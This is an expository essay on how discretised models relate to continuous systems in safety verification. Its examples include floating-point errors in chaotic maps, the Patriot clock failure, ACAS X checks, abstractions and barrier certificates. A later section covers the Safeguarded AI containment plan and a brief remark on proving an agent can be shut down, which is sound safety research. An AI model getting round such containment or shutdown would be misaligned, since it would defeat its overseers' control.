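In *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019) examined how far the problem extends beyond doubling by studying the map x → βx mod 1 for many values of β, using the 32-bit numbers common in scientific computing. A deterministic model with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so they could find every cycle in the 32-bit version of the map and the share of starting points that lead to each. From these they calculated the averages that an ideal simulation would give with unlimited running time and starting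 points, and compared them with the exact averages for real numbers.

For every even β, the stored map ends at 0, as it does for doubling. For odd β, the errors were small, though about a hundred times larger than rounding alone would explain. Fractional values gave the most worrying results. With β = 3/2, the real map has infinitely many cycles, while the stored map has ten, the longest of them 11,050 steps. The errors in the averages of x, x² and so on up to x¹⁰⁰ reached about 2.5% for β = 5/4, 7.5% for 3/2 and 14% for 4/3. Such errors are harder to notice than an average that is always 0, because an average that is 7% off looks like an ordinary result.

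Boghosian and colleagues argue that more digits would not fix the problem. This is true for doubling, because extra digits only delay the arrival at 0. For fractional β, the percentages above come from 32-bit arithmetic, and the claim about longer formats is inferred from the pattern of the cycles. They also expect similar errors in simulations of turbulence and molecules, but this is a conjecture, since the map is far simpler than either.

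Defenders of numerical simulation can point to shadowing. In the 1980s, Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi showed that, for certain chaotic systems, a computed path can stay close to a true path for a very large number of steps. That true path starts from a slightly different point than the one the user entered, so a simulation may be wrong about the system's actual future but still describe one it could have had.

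This answers the fear that computed paths are pure fiction, but it doesn't make the long-run forecast reliable, as the doubling map shows. Doubling a binary fraction involves no rounding, so the computed path that ends at 0 is also a true path of the real map, which is the closest shadowing possible. But that path is extremely untypical, and its long-run share of time in danger is 0 instead of ½. A safety argument needs computed paths to be both possible and representative. Some systems may not allow long-time shadowing at all. *Computed chaos or numerical errors* cites a review by Do and Lai, which indicates that it is impossible for non-hyperbolic systems. A system is hyperbolic, roughly, if its motion steadily stretches small differences in some directions and steadily shrinks them in all the others.

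A much coarser model of the doubling map does better, which shows that finer resolution does not guarantee a better model. It divides the interval into two cells, below ½ and from ½ upwards, and each cell leads to either cell with probability ½. The first binary digit of x determines the present cell, and the second determines the next one. If the starting point is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval, the digits behave exactly like independent tosses of a fair coin. The two-state model therefore has the Markov property, and it correctly puts the system in danger half the time. It works because its random transitions represent the digits that the cells omit, whereas the 53-digit model treats the digits it omits as zeros.

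Physical noise has a similar effect, since small disturbances keep a real system from running out of digits. A braking cart isn't chaotic, so the spread in its stopping points doesn't double every second, though it can still be dangerous.

### A clock in a missile battery

Rounding can also do harm without any chaos. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a computer that measured time slightly wrongly.

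The battery's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the computer had to convert that count to seconds and combine it with the missile's speed. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal expansion, so the computer's 24-bit registers stored a truncated value. The converted time was wrong by only about one part in a million, but the error in seconds grew steadily with the time since the last restart.

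| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After detecting a possible Scud, the radar examined only the area where it expected to find the missile next. According to GAO, the target fell outside this area once the system had run for about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours. The last figure in the table may be somewhat high, because the speed GAO gives for a Scud, about 3,750 miles per hour, implies a shift closer to 575 m, but either distance was far more than enough to lose the missile.

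The Army had learned of the error two weeks earlier from Israeli data, which showed the search area shifting by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Army officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot long enough for this to matter, since its designers had meant it to stay in one place for only a few hours. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock and its error to zero.

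The timing error would have been minor without a second, subtler mistake. To track a missile, the computer needed the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times contained nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other would remove almost all of it. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than 2 mm. But as Skeel (1992) explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, programmers had added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the places that needed it. This partial fix made the result worse, because the computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one and the errors no longer cancelled.

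Skeel adds that people had expressed serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so perhaps a perfect clock would not have saved the barracks. But the software error prevented the battery from even attempting an interception. The Patriot's rounding was adequate for the few hours of operation its designers expected, which shows that a claim about rounding in a digital agent is incomplete unless it states how long the system may run.

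### ACAS X

The designers of ACAS X, unlike the Patriot's, deliberately modelled the world as discrete states, and researchers have compared the result with continuous motion in unusual detail. ACAS X is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing to succeed the one large passenger aircraft already carried. It tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and gives the pilot instructions to climb, to descend or to avoid one of these, but never to turn. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

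The designers of ACAS X divided the possible encounters into a grid and modelled them as an MDP. They gave a near collision a large penalty and each piece of advice a small one, because needless alerts disturb pilots. A computer then worked backwards from possible outcomes to score every action at every grid point. In flight, the system looks up the scores at the grid points around the current situation, interpolates between them and recommends the action with the highest interpolated score.

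In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked this table against a model in which the aircraft move continuously. For each piece of advice, they derived a formula for the situations in which following it prevents a near collision, and proved the formula correct with a theorem-proving program for hybrid systems. They could then test any grid point with simple arithmetic, without simulating the infinitely many flights that might follow from it.

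Jeannin and colleagues reduce the three-dimensional problem to two dimensions "without loss of generality" and, unlike Garcia, prove that nothing relevant is lost. They assume that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, so the intruder moves in a straight line relative to the pilot's own aircraft. If that line misses the aircraft by a sideways distance n, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with the 500-foot radius reduced to √(500² − n²).

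The grid had 648,591,384,375 points across seven dimensions, including 101 horizontal distances, 45 differences in height and 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues checked every point, leaving out only one recently added kind of advice, for encounters with several intruders, that their model didn't handle. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the proven condition while some other available advice met it. They found about 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points) when pilots take three seconds to respond, and about 15.6 billion (2.4%) when pilots respond at once.

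In one of them, the two aircraft approach head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. If both carry on, they swap heights and pass with about 1,000 feet between them. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. The pilot's aircraft levels off after rising about 155 feet, and the intruder, still descending, passes it with a vertical gap of 67 feet. A major cause was that the table estimated the horizontal timing of the encounter inaccurately, and the developers began to improve that part of the system as a result. A longer article, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports that the developers had also found similar behaviour in their own simulations.

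Not all of the 15 billion counterexamples would lead to collisions, and discretisation is not to blame for all of them. The 2015 check assumes that the pilot follows the first advice forever, but ACAS X can change its advice every second. It often deliberately starts with a mild instruction and strengthens it only if necessary. The proven conditions also allow for the pilot's worst permitted behaviour, so some advice that fails them is safe in practice. Every counterexample lies exactly on a grid point, where interpolation plays no part.

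The 2016 article therefore also tested whether later advice could still correct the first. Between about 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumptions about pilots' delays and accelerations. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table's advice is to keep descending. By the time the pilot can act on a second instruction, even the strongest available climb or descent is too late to prevent a near collision. An initial instruction to climb would have avoided it.

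The remaining 97.7% of points in the 2015 study are not all safe, because they include points where no available advice met the proven condition. The model also assumes that both aircraft's positions are known perfectly and that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, call such restrictions on the intruder severe and say they limit the guarantees in real encounters.

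This work matters to the discretisation assumption mainly because its check came from outside the discrete model. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou had earlier analysed an MDP based on the ACAS X design, calculating the probabilities of various undesirable events. Jeannin and colleagues point out that this approach inherits many of the system's assumptions, including errors from its discretised motion. If the MDP gives the wrong time for two aircraft to meet, even a flawless analysis of that MDP will repeat the error.

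Even this very large check covered only the grid points, and the 2016 article calls it a thorough test but not a verification. Interpolation can recommend an action that is not the best at any of the surrounding points. Suppose that "climb" scores 10 at one grid point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" each score 5, so "level off" has the highest score, although it is not the best action at either grid point. Checking the advice at those two points would not test whether levelling off is safe between them.

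In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues were discussing with the developers how to build the proven conditions into ACAS X. One option was to penalise unproven advice while computing the table, and another was to add the penalty to the adjustments the system already makes in flight. The third was to check each recommendation just before it reaches the pilot and replace it if it fails. They considered the third option the cleanest in concept, with strong theoretical guarantees wherever the continuous model's assumptions hold, but it would need an extra decision-making component.

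## Discrete models with guarantees for the continuous system

Checking each ACAS X recommendation against a continuous formula would catch mistakes in the table after it was built. A designer can also build the discrete model so that its mistakes never make an unsafe system look safe. The cells can be just as coarse, but the model includes a bound on the error they might introduce, and a proof of safety has to hold for any error within that bound.

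*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this approach from ordinary numerical discretisation. Engineers who want an optimal policy often lay a grid over the state space so that a computer can calculate it, and such methods often have no guarantee of correctness. The approach the paper surveys also uses a grid, but adds a proof of how the finite model relates to the continuous system.

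### Building a conservative abstraction

A conservative abstraction is a discrete model that includes every behaviour of the continuous system, and perhaps some extra ones. Reißig (2009), in *Computing abstractions of nonlinear systems*, puts this in terms of histories: the abstraction must be able to generate every sequence of cells that the real system can pass through. Peper and colleagues describe how to build one. For the cart, with its brakes fully on and one reading per second, the construction goes as follows:

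1. Divide the state space into cells. They again measure 1 m by 1 m/s, and each includes its lower edges but not its upper ones, so that every state belongs to exactly one cell. A stationary cart gets separate cells, one for each metre of track, and everything from 10 m onwards is a single cell called "wall".
2. Bound where each cell can go in one step. A second of braking takes a cart from (x, v) to (x + v − 0.5, v − 1), or to a standstill if v is below 1. From the familiar cell between 6 and 7 m and between 2 and 3 m/s (cell A), the cart arrives between 7.5 and 9.5 m, at between 1 and 2 m/s.
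3. Add a transition to every cell that this range touches. Cell A gets three, to the cells that begin at 7, 8 and 9 m.
4. Check the property. A program called a model checker follows every path through the cells. One path from A leads to the cell between 8 and 9 m, and another second of braking from there leads to between 8.5 and 10.5 m, which includes the wall. The check therefore fails for A.
5. Refine where the check fails, by splitting cells and repeating the earlier steps.

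A braking cart never rolls backwards, so its position at the end of a step is the furthest it has reached. In this example, if the cart's position is safe at every reading, it is also safe between readings.

The failed check rules out all of cell A, including the state (6, 2), from which the cart would stop at 8 m with two metres to spare. The failure means only that the model can't prove the cell safe, and about 64% of A is in fact safe. If the cells are halved in both length and speed range, the quarter of A that contains (6, 2) passes the check. Halving them again raises the proven share to about 44%. No finite grid of rectangles can prove the whole 64% safe, because the curve x + v²/2 = 10 always cuts through some of them.

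Step 2 is easy for the cart because its motion has a simple formula. For other systems, Peper and colleagues describe three methods. The quickest is to draw a box, with sides parallel to the axes, around everywhere the cell can go. For a linear system, the modeller only needs to compute where the cell's corners go. For a nonlinear one, the modeller can compute where the centre goes and add a margin for how fast nearby trajectories separate. A polytope, a shape whose flat sides can face any direction, usually fits more tightly but takes longer to compute. The carts from A, for instance, end up in a slanted region with half the area of the box around it.

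The third method, sampling, simulates the system from random states and records the transitions that occur. Sampling never adds an impossible transition, but it can miss a rare one, so the result is not strictly conservative. Peper and colleagues kept drawing samples until they had 99% confidence that the unseen transitions had a total probability below 1%. This took about 1.4 million samples for each of two test systems and 19 million for a third. The 1% bound applies to states drawn evenly from the whole state space, and dangerous states can easily make up less than 1% of that space.

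Engineers often lack accurate equations of motion. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to get guarantees from recorded data instead. One uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the present state changes by a given amount. For example, if two carts' positions and speeds each differ by at most some amount, they differ by at most twice that amount after a second of braking. Given this limit, one measurement of where a cart goes from the centre of a cell bounds where every cart in the cell can go. But engineers have to know the limit, and they cannot prove it from a finite set of measurements without further assumptions.

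### What carries over to the real system

The formal link between a continuous system and its abstraction is a simulation relation. It pairs states of the system with cells so that two conditions hold:

- Every state of the system is paired with at least one cell.
- If state x is paired with cell q, and the system can move from x to x′, then the model can move from q to some cell q′ that is paired with x′.

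For a grid, one pairs each state with the cell that contains it, and the third step of the construction ensures the second condition. Applying that condition repeatedly matches every run of the cart with a run of cells. So if no run of cells from a given starting cell reaches the wall, no cart that starts in that cell reaches it either. A guarantee that nothing bad ever happens therefore carries over from the abstraction to the system.

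The argument must also handle cells that are only partly bad. Peper and colleagues distinguish what may hold in a cell, because it holds for at least one state in it, from what must hold, because it holds for every state in it. Suppose again that a footpath crosses the track between 4.5 and 5.5 m. The cell between 4 and 5 m counts as footpath in a proof that the cart stays off the footpath, but not in a proof that the cart reaches it.

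A good outcome that is possible in the abstraction may be impossible in the continuous system. For example, suppose that a charging point replaces the wall at 10 m and that the cart starts in the cell between 7 and 8 m and between 1 and 2 m/s (cell B). The abstraction contains a path from B to the charging point through the cell between 9 and 10 m with speeds below 1 m/s (cell C). But x + v²/2 is less than 8 + 2 for every state in B, so every cart that brakes from there stops before the charging point. Similarly, a conservative abstraction can establish that an agent stays shut down once it has been shut down, but a path to shutdown in the abstraction does not establish that the operators can shut the agent down, since there may be no real run that follows that path.

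Proving that a desired outcome is achievable requires a policy that works for every transition in the model, including the extra ones. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (Zamani, Pola and colleagues, 2010) uses a stricter relation called alternating simulation. For every action in the model, the real system must have an action whose possible results each match a possible result of the model's action. A controller that succeeds in the model regardless of which successor state follows each action therefore also succeeds in the real system, to within the precision of the match.

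If the search finds no such controller, one may still exist for the original system. Samari and colleagues call an abstraction "sound" if a controller that works on it also works on the original system. They call it "complete" if, in addition, failing to find a controller for the abstraction means that none exists for the original system.

### Spurious transitions and self-loops

A spurious transition joins two cells although no state in one leads to any state in the other. It appears when the box around a cell's possible destinations includes cells that the system cannot reach from there. But an abstraction can contain impossible paths even if every transition is real. For example, a cart at 7.9 m moving at 1.9 m/s goes from B to C, and a cart at 9.9 m moving at 0.9 m/s goes from C into the wall. No cart does both, because carts coming from B enter C short of 9.5 m.

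The separate cells for a stationary cart prevent a more extreme version of this. Without them, a cart standing at 0.2 m with its brakes on would share a cell with one at 0.9 m moving at 0.8 m/s, which rolls into the next cell before it stops. Once stopped there, it would share a cell with another moving cart, and so on. The model would then contain a path on which a parked cart moves ten metres and hits the wall, and the check would fail for every cell on the track.

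Reißig traces such paths to the model's short memory. The simplest abstraction requires only that each pair of successive cells matches some real motion. An abstraction with a memory span of two requires that, for any three successive cells in a path, a single real trajectory passes through all three. This rules out both the path from B to the wall and the creeping cart. Longer memory spans generally make abstractions more accurate but take more computation.

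Another remedy is to split cells, as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) does. It starts from a path on which the check fails and tests whether any real trajectory follows it. The program takes all the states in the first cell, moves them one step, keeps those that land in the second cell, and continues along the path. If no states are left, the path is impossible, and the program splits a cell to separate the states the system can reach from those it cannot. For the path from B, one cut through C at 9.5 m is enough. The check now succeeds for B, because carts from B reach only the nearer half of C, and every cart there stops before 10 m.

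A self-loop is a transition from a cell back to itself. The cart that coasts at 0.5 m/s through cells 1 m long spends two readings in each, so a conservative abstraction must allow it to stay. But the abstraction doesn't record how long the cart has been there, so it includes a run in which the cart stays forever. Self-loops can therefore prevent a proof that the cart eventually arrives somewhere, though they rarely interfere with a proof that it avoids something.

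Peper and colleagues delete a self-loop if they can show that every trajectory leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps. To show this, they repeatedly work out which part of the cell could still be occupied. After one second, the coasting cart can only be in the far half of its cell, and after two seconds it must have left, so they can delete the self-loop. The resulting model is suitable only for claims about the order of events, and no longer for claims about their timing. A cell that contains a resting point keeps its self-loop, because the system may really stay there.

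They also offer a statistical version. If 100 randomly chosen runs all leave the cell, one can be 90% confident that at least 97.7% of runs do. (The tutorial prints 79%, because it puts the limit of ten steps where its own formula requires the number of runs.)

Peper and colleagues tested these methods on three systems: a linear system that spirals towards a fixed point; Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a neural network drives a weak car up a hill; and a unicycle that steers around an obstacle to a goal. In each case, the specification requires the system to reach its target eventually. A cell is truly good if a much finer analysis finds that the system meets the specification from every point in the cell. The table gives the percentage of truly good cells that the model checker verified, before and after the non-statistical deletion of self-loops.

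| System | Boxes | Polytopes | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.1 → 93.1 | 94.1 → 94.1 | 94.2 → 94.2 |
| Mountain Car | 83.6 → 89.5 | 89.1 → 89.8 | 90.0 → 93.3 |
| Unicycle | 19.2 → 19.6 | 19.5 → 40.1 | 24.0 → 63.0 |

The unicycle, which has three state variables instead of two, is by far the hardest case. Deleting self-loops barely helps the box method there, presumably because many other spurious transitions remain. The best figure, 63%, comes from sampling, so its guarantee is statistical. The best method with a strict guarantee proves only 40% of the good cells.

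CEGAR gave mixed results. For Mountain Car, Peper and colleagues started with 400 cells and used boxes. Refinement increased the number of cells to about 6,500 and the verified share from 8% to 43%, but building the model took 77 minutes. Selective splitting did much worse here than a plain grid of 10,000 equal cells, which took 0.2 seconds to build and verified 84%. For the unicycle, the verified share fell from 9.4% to 4.5% with boxes and stayed about the same with polytopes, although Peper and colleagues describe it as essentially unchanged. The measure may partly explain the fall, since splitting a cell can add good cells to the total without verifying any of them.

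### Approximate bisimulation

A conservative abstraction does not limit how far its extra behaviours can differ from real ones. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) developed approximate bisimulation, a relation that does limit this difference. They argue that exact relations, which require two systems to produce identical observations, are too restrictive and too fragile for systems that interact with the physical world.

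*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (Pola, Girard and Tabuada, 2007) defines two systems as ε-bisimilar if their states can be paired so that three conditions hold. Every state of each system belongs to at least one pair. The two states in a pair are at most ε apart. Whenever either system moves from a paired state, the other can move so that their new states are again paired.

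Because the matching works in both directions, results about what the model can reach carry over to the real system, as do results about safety, with an error of at most ε. For example, if ε is 0.25 m and every run of the model stays below 9.75 m, every reading of the real system is below 10 m. If some run of the model reaches a charging point, some run of the real system comes within 0.25 m of it.

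Pola and colleagues prove that such a finite model exists for any system with a bounded state space that is incrementally stable. Incremental stability means that two trajectories with the same inputs draw together over time, wherever they start. Formally, if they start a distance r apart, then after time t their distance is at most β(r, t), where β shrinks to zero as t grows. The grid has to satisfy

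β(ε, τ) + μ + η/2 ≤ ε

where τ is the sampling interval, μ is the error from replacing the real inputs with a discrete set, and η is the spacing of the grid. Suppose the real state and the model's state are ε apart. After one interval, stability has reduced the gap to β(ε, τ), the approximate input adds up to μ, and rounding to the nearest grid point adds up to η/2. If the total is still no more than ε, the error never exceeds ε, however long the system runs.

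Their example is a pendulum with friction and a motor, whose angle and speed (in radians and radians per second) each stay between −1 and 1. With a grid spacing of 0.4 and a sampling interval of 2 seconds, a model with only 25 states stays within 0.25 of the real pendulum indefinitely. The motor input has to be divided much more finely, into about 20,000 settings. The guarantee holds only at the samples taken every 2 seconds and doesn't cover the motion between them.

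The cart is not incrementally stable. Two carts that brake from the same speed, a metre apart, are still a metre apart when they stop, and if their speeds differ, the gap can grow. Feedback can sometimes make a system stable, for instance by steering every cart towards the same point, but Pola and colleagues warn that this may require larger inputs than the machine can deliver.

Some unstable systems have no approximately bisimilar discrete model. Pola and colleagues give the example of a quantity x that grows at a rate equal to its own size, so the gap between trajectories from any two different starting points grows exponentially. A discrete model has at most countably many states, but there are uncountably many starting points, so two of them must share a state of the model. The trajectories from these two points must both stay within ε of the model's trajectory from that state, and therefore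 within 2ε of each other, but the gap between them eventually exceeds 2ε. The proof works for every ε and even for models with infinitely many states, so it contradicts any general claim that discrete states lose nothing. It requires that x can grow without limit.

One can still build a conservative model without stability. Zamani and colleagues require only a known bound on the gap between two trajectories at each moment, and this bound may grow with time. For the cart, as long as it keeps moving, the gap after t seconds is at most (1 + t) times the initial gap. To account for this growth, their construction adds a transition to every grid point within the enlarged gap. They show that this works for any smooth control system, as long as only its behaviour within a bounded region matters. The guarantee goes only one way, so failing to find a controller on the model doesn't prove that none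 exists for the continuous system. *Approximately symbolic models for a class of continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2019) also describes incremental stability as restrictive and establishes only a one-way relation.

### Interval MDPs

If the track is wet and the brakes sometimes slip, the same state can lead to different outcomes, and the question becomes how probable a collision is. An ordinary MDP needs one probability for each transition, but the true value depends on where in the cell the cart is. An interval MDP instead gives each transition lower and upper probability bounds that hold for every state in the cell.

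Suppose that a model has three states, "approaching", "stopped" and "wall", and that the cart never leaves the last two. From "approaching", the probabilities for the next second are:

- between 0.05 and 0.20 that the cart is still approaching,
- between 0.70 and 0.90 that it has stopped safely,
- between 0.01 and 0.10 that it has hit the wall.

The actual probabilities must add up to 1. In the worst case, they are 0.20 for approaching, 0.70 for stopping and 0.10 for hitting the wall, so the probability U of ever hitting the wall satisfies U = 0.10 + 0.20U, which gives 12.5%. In the best case, they are 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01, so the corresponding probability L satisfies L = 0.01 + 0.09L, which gives about 1.1%. These bounds remain valid even if the probabilities change from one second to the next, as they will when the cart moves to a different part of the cell.

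The model therefore proves that the system meets a requirement to keep the risk below 15% and fails a requirement to keep it below 1%. For a limit of 5%, the model is inconclusive, and the modeller has to refine it. An ordinary MDP with the probabilities 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 would have given a risk of 5.6%, without showing that the true value might be more than twice as high.

The coasting cart shows how loose the bounds can be. With cells 1 m long, the probability that the cart leaves its cell in the next second is 0 if it is in the first half of the cell and 1 if it is in the second half, so the model's interval for that probability is 0 to 1. For the pedestrian who will be standing four cells ahead in eight seconds, the resulting bounds on the probability of an encounter are 0% and 100%. These bounds are correct, unlike the ordinary MDP's 27%, but useless. With cells half a metre long,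 the cart leaves its cell every second, so both bounds on the probability of an encounter are 100%.

### The dispute over Safeguarded AI

An exchange under *A list of core AI safety problems*, a 2023 post by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), was about whether such bounds could ever cover an advanced AI system. The post outlines Safeguarded AI, a plan for getting useful work out of a very capable AI system that nobody has reason to trust. ARIA, a British government research agency, has since funded a programme of the same name.

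Under the plan, the system stays inside a sealed computing environment and proposes a policy, which is a much smaller neural network. The policy leaves the environment only with a proof that it meets a formal specification, such as the absence of a catastrophe, in a formal model of the relevant part of the world. davidad expects the proofs to bound probabilities, because nobody can know enough about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence will occur.

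One commenter doubted that this was feasible even in principle. Existing tools such as COOL-MC, as the commenter understood them, query a neural network's policy state by state, build a finite table of transitions, and then verify the table. A model of the world would have far too many states and actions for that. The commenter thought the verifier would have to either stop at a resource limit, leaving out some states and actions, or merge states into coarser ones, making the result depend on how well they were merged.

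In reply, davidad accepted much of the objection. He agreed that verifying real-world systems involves reducing uncountable state spaces to finite ones, that machine learning would probably do most of this reduction, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he held that sound probabilistic bounds on an uncountable model can be obtained in finite time, and referred the commenter to interval MDPs. If the bounds were too loose to justify confidence in a policy, he argued, the policy would never be let out of containment. He called this failure "a flop rather than a foom", where "foom" is slang for an AI system's runaway growth in power.

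davidad is right about soundness. If the intervals cover every state in each merged cell, a poor choice of cells makes the bounds wider but never false, as with the coasting cart. Machine learning can therefore choose the cells safely, since the bounds hold for any division of the state space. It cannot simply estimate the intervals from samples, because the guarantee would again be only statistical and could miss rare transitions that nobody has observed. The bounds are also sound only for the mathematical model of the world, which may be wrong.

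The commenter's worry about scale is harder to answer, and davidad largely shares it. He does not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and the unicycle, with only three state variables, already gives some idea of why. He hopes powerful AI systems will help search for proofs that combine many types of argument instead of relying on one enormous grid. These might include functions that certify safety without dividing the state space into cells. This approach requires a way to assemble a model of the world from parts at different levels of detail, which he calls the hard part. The commenter said the reply made a lot of sense.

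The claim that failure would be harmless also depends on what people do when a proof fails. A loose bound keeps a policy contained only if its owners refuse to release policies that haven't been proven safe. In the unicycle tests, most truly good cells failed the strict check. Owners who faced similar results would know that many of the policies they were holding back were probably safe, and would have a strong incentive to release some of them without a proof.

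## Safety proofs made directly on continuous states

Barrier certificates, the functions that davidad hopes will replace one enormous grid, already exist for small systems. They belong to a group of methods that treat position and speed as real numbers throughout the proof. These methods are the best argument for keeping the model continuous.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B that gives a number for every state. Suppose that the state s changes at the rate f(s). Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Lamperski (2014), in *Automata Theory Meets Barrier Certificates*, set out conditions that in the simplest case amount to these:

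- B(s) ≤ 0 in every state where the system may start.
- B(s) > 0 in every unsafe state, including the boundary of the unsafe region.
- B never increases along the motion outside the unsafe region, so ∇B(s) · f(s) ≤ 0 there.

A system that meets these conditions never becomes unsafe, because that would require B to go from 0 or less to a positive value. But B can't rise before the system enters the unsafe region, and it can't jump on entry because it changes continuously.

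For the cart, B = x + v²/2 − 10 works. It measures how far past the wall's position a braking cart would stop, and it is negative if the cart would stop short. Under full braking, x changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −1, so

dB/dt = v + v × (−1) = 0

Once the cart has stopped, nothing changes at all. A cart that starts with B at or below 0 therefore keeps it there, and since v²/2 is never negative, x never exceeds 10. The cart never passes the wall. (The second condition fails at a single point, a cart at rest exactly at 10 m, where B is 0. Counting only states at least a millimetre past the wall as unsafe repairs this, and the millimetre can be made as small as one likes.)

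This short calculation proves safety for every state from which a braking cart stops in time, including the whole 64% of cell A that no finite grid of rectangles could cover. The proof holds at every instant, not only at the readings, and doesn't require solving the equations of motion. Suppose that the braking varies unpredictably between 1 and 1.5 m/s². Nobody can then calculate where the cart will be in two seconds, but B changes at the rate v(1 − b), where b is the braking rate. This rate of change is never positive, so the proof still works.

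For less convenient systems, a computer has to search for B. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues do this for systems with polynomial laws of motion by making B a polynomial with unknown coefficients. Each condition then requires a polynomial to be nonnegative in a certain region. A sum of squares is never negative, and finding coefficients that produce one is a standard optimisation problem. But some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, so the search can miss a valid certificate.

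Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also handle requirements about the order of events, such as never reaching one region after visiting another. A small automaton tracks how much of the requirement has been met, and barrier certificates rule out the forbidden sequences of steps. The proof therefore uses discrete states, but they come from the requirement, so their number doesn't grow with the size of the physical state space.

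### Barrier certificates for noisy systems

If the motion is random, a certificate can bound the probability of failure. The usual certificate is a function W that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and is at most p in every starting state. The expected value of W after the next step must never exceed its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most p. If it were higher, W would reach 1 so often that its average would rise above p.

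Suppose that the cart brakes on a wet track from 4.9 m at 3 m/s, so that its predicted stopping point, x + v²/2, is 9.4 m. In each second of braking, this point moves 0.2 m back with probability ⅔ and 0.2 m forward with probability ⅓. Take

W = 2^((x + v²/2 − 10)/0.2)

W halves when the stopping point moves back and doubles when it moves forward, so its expected next value is ⅔ × W/2 + ⅓ × 2W = W. W starts at 2⁻³ and is at least 1 at the wall, so the probability of hitting the wall is at most 12.5%.

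This is only an upper bound. A cart that stops after three seconds hits the wall only if the stopping point moves forward all three times, which has a probability of 1/27, or about 3.7%. The certificate's bound is higher because it also covers braking that goes on forever. Unlike an interval MDP, the certificate gives no lower bound, so it could not show that the cart violates a requirement to keep the risk below 2%. Lavaei and colleagues describe such upper bounds for both limited and unlimited periods. The conditions can be looser over a limited period: if W may rise by up to c per step on average, the bound after N steps is p + cN.

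### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Somebody guesses a barrier certificate and then checks it. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, one instead defines a function that gives the exact answer and tries to calculate it. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a game in which a controller acts to keep the system safe and a disturbance acts to make it fail. Let the function g(s) be positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For the cart, g can be 10 − x, the distance to the wall.

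The value function V(τ, s) is the lowest value that g reaches in the next τ seconds if the controller and the disturbance both play as well as possible. For the cart, V is the smallest distance to the wall, which is negative if the cart goes past it. If V is positive, the controller can keep the system safe whatever the disturbance does. The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a failure within τ seconds.

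Without a disturbance, the cart does best to brake. If it has enough time to stop, V = 10 − x − v²/2, which is the barrier certificate with its sign reversed. From (6.5 m, 2.5 m/s), V is 0.375 m. Suppose a tailwind can accelerate the cart by up to 0.2 m/s². In the worst case, the cart then slows at only 0.8 m/s² and needs v²/1.6 metres to stop. V from the same state is now about −0.41 m, so the state belongs to the tube.

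In general, V solves the equation

max{∂V/∂τ − H(s, ∇V), V − g(s)} = 0, with V(0, s) = g(s)

where H(s, ∇V) is the largest value of ∇V · f that the controller can secure against the worst disturbance. The second term can't be positive, because the lowest value of g over a period that includes the present is at most its present value. Where the worst moment is now, V equals g. Where it lies ahead, the first term is zero and describes how V changes as the period gets longer.

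The cart has a formula for V, but most systems don't, so standard solvers store V at the points of a grid even though the method is defined on continuous states. Givens and colleagues use such a solver as a reference for a chase between two aircraft, which has three state variables and needs 531,441 points at 81 per variable. At the same resolution, their largest example, a quadrotor with 13 variables, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ points. The grid approximates a function that is defined without it, which is better than assuming that the world consists of cells. But the true value may be −0.01 where the computed value is 0.01, so a safety proof still needs a bound on the numerical error.

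DeepReach, a method from 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V at a given state and time. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the computing resources it needs depend mainly on how complicated V is and much less on the number of variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results from a related method on problems with up to 80 dimensions.

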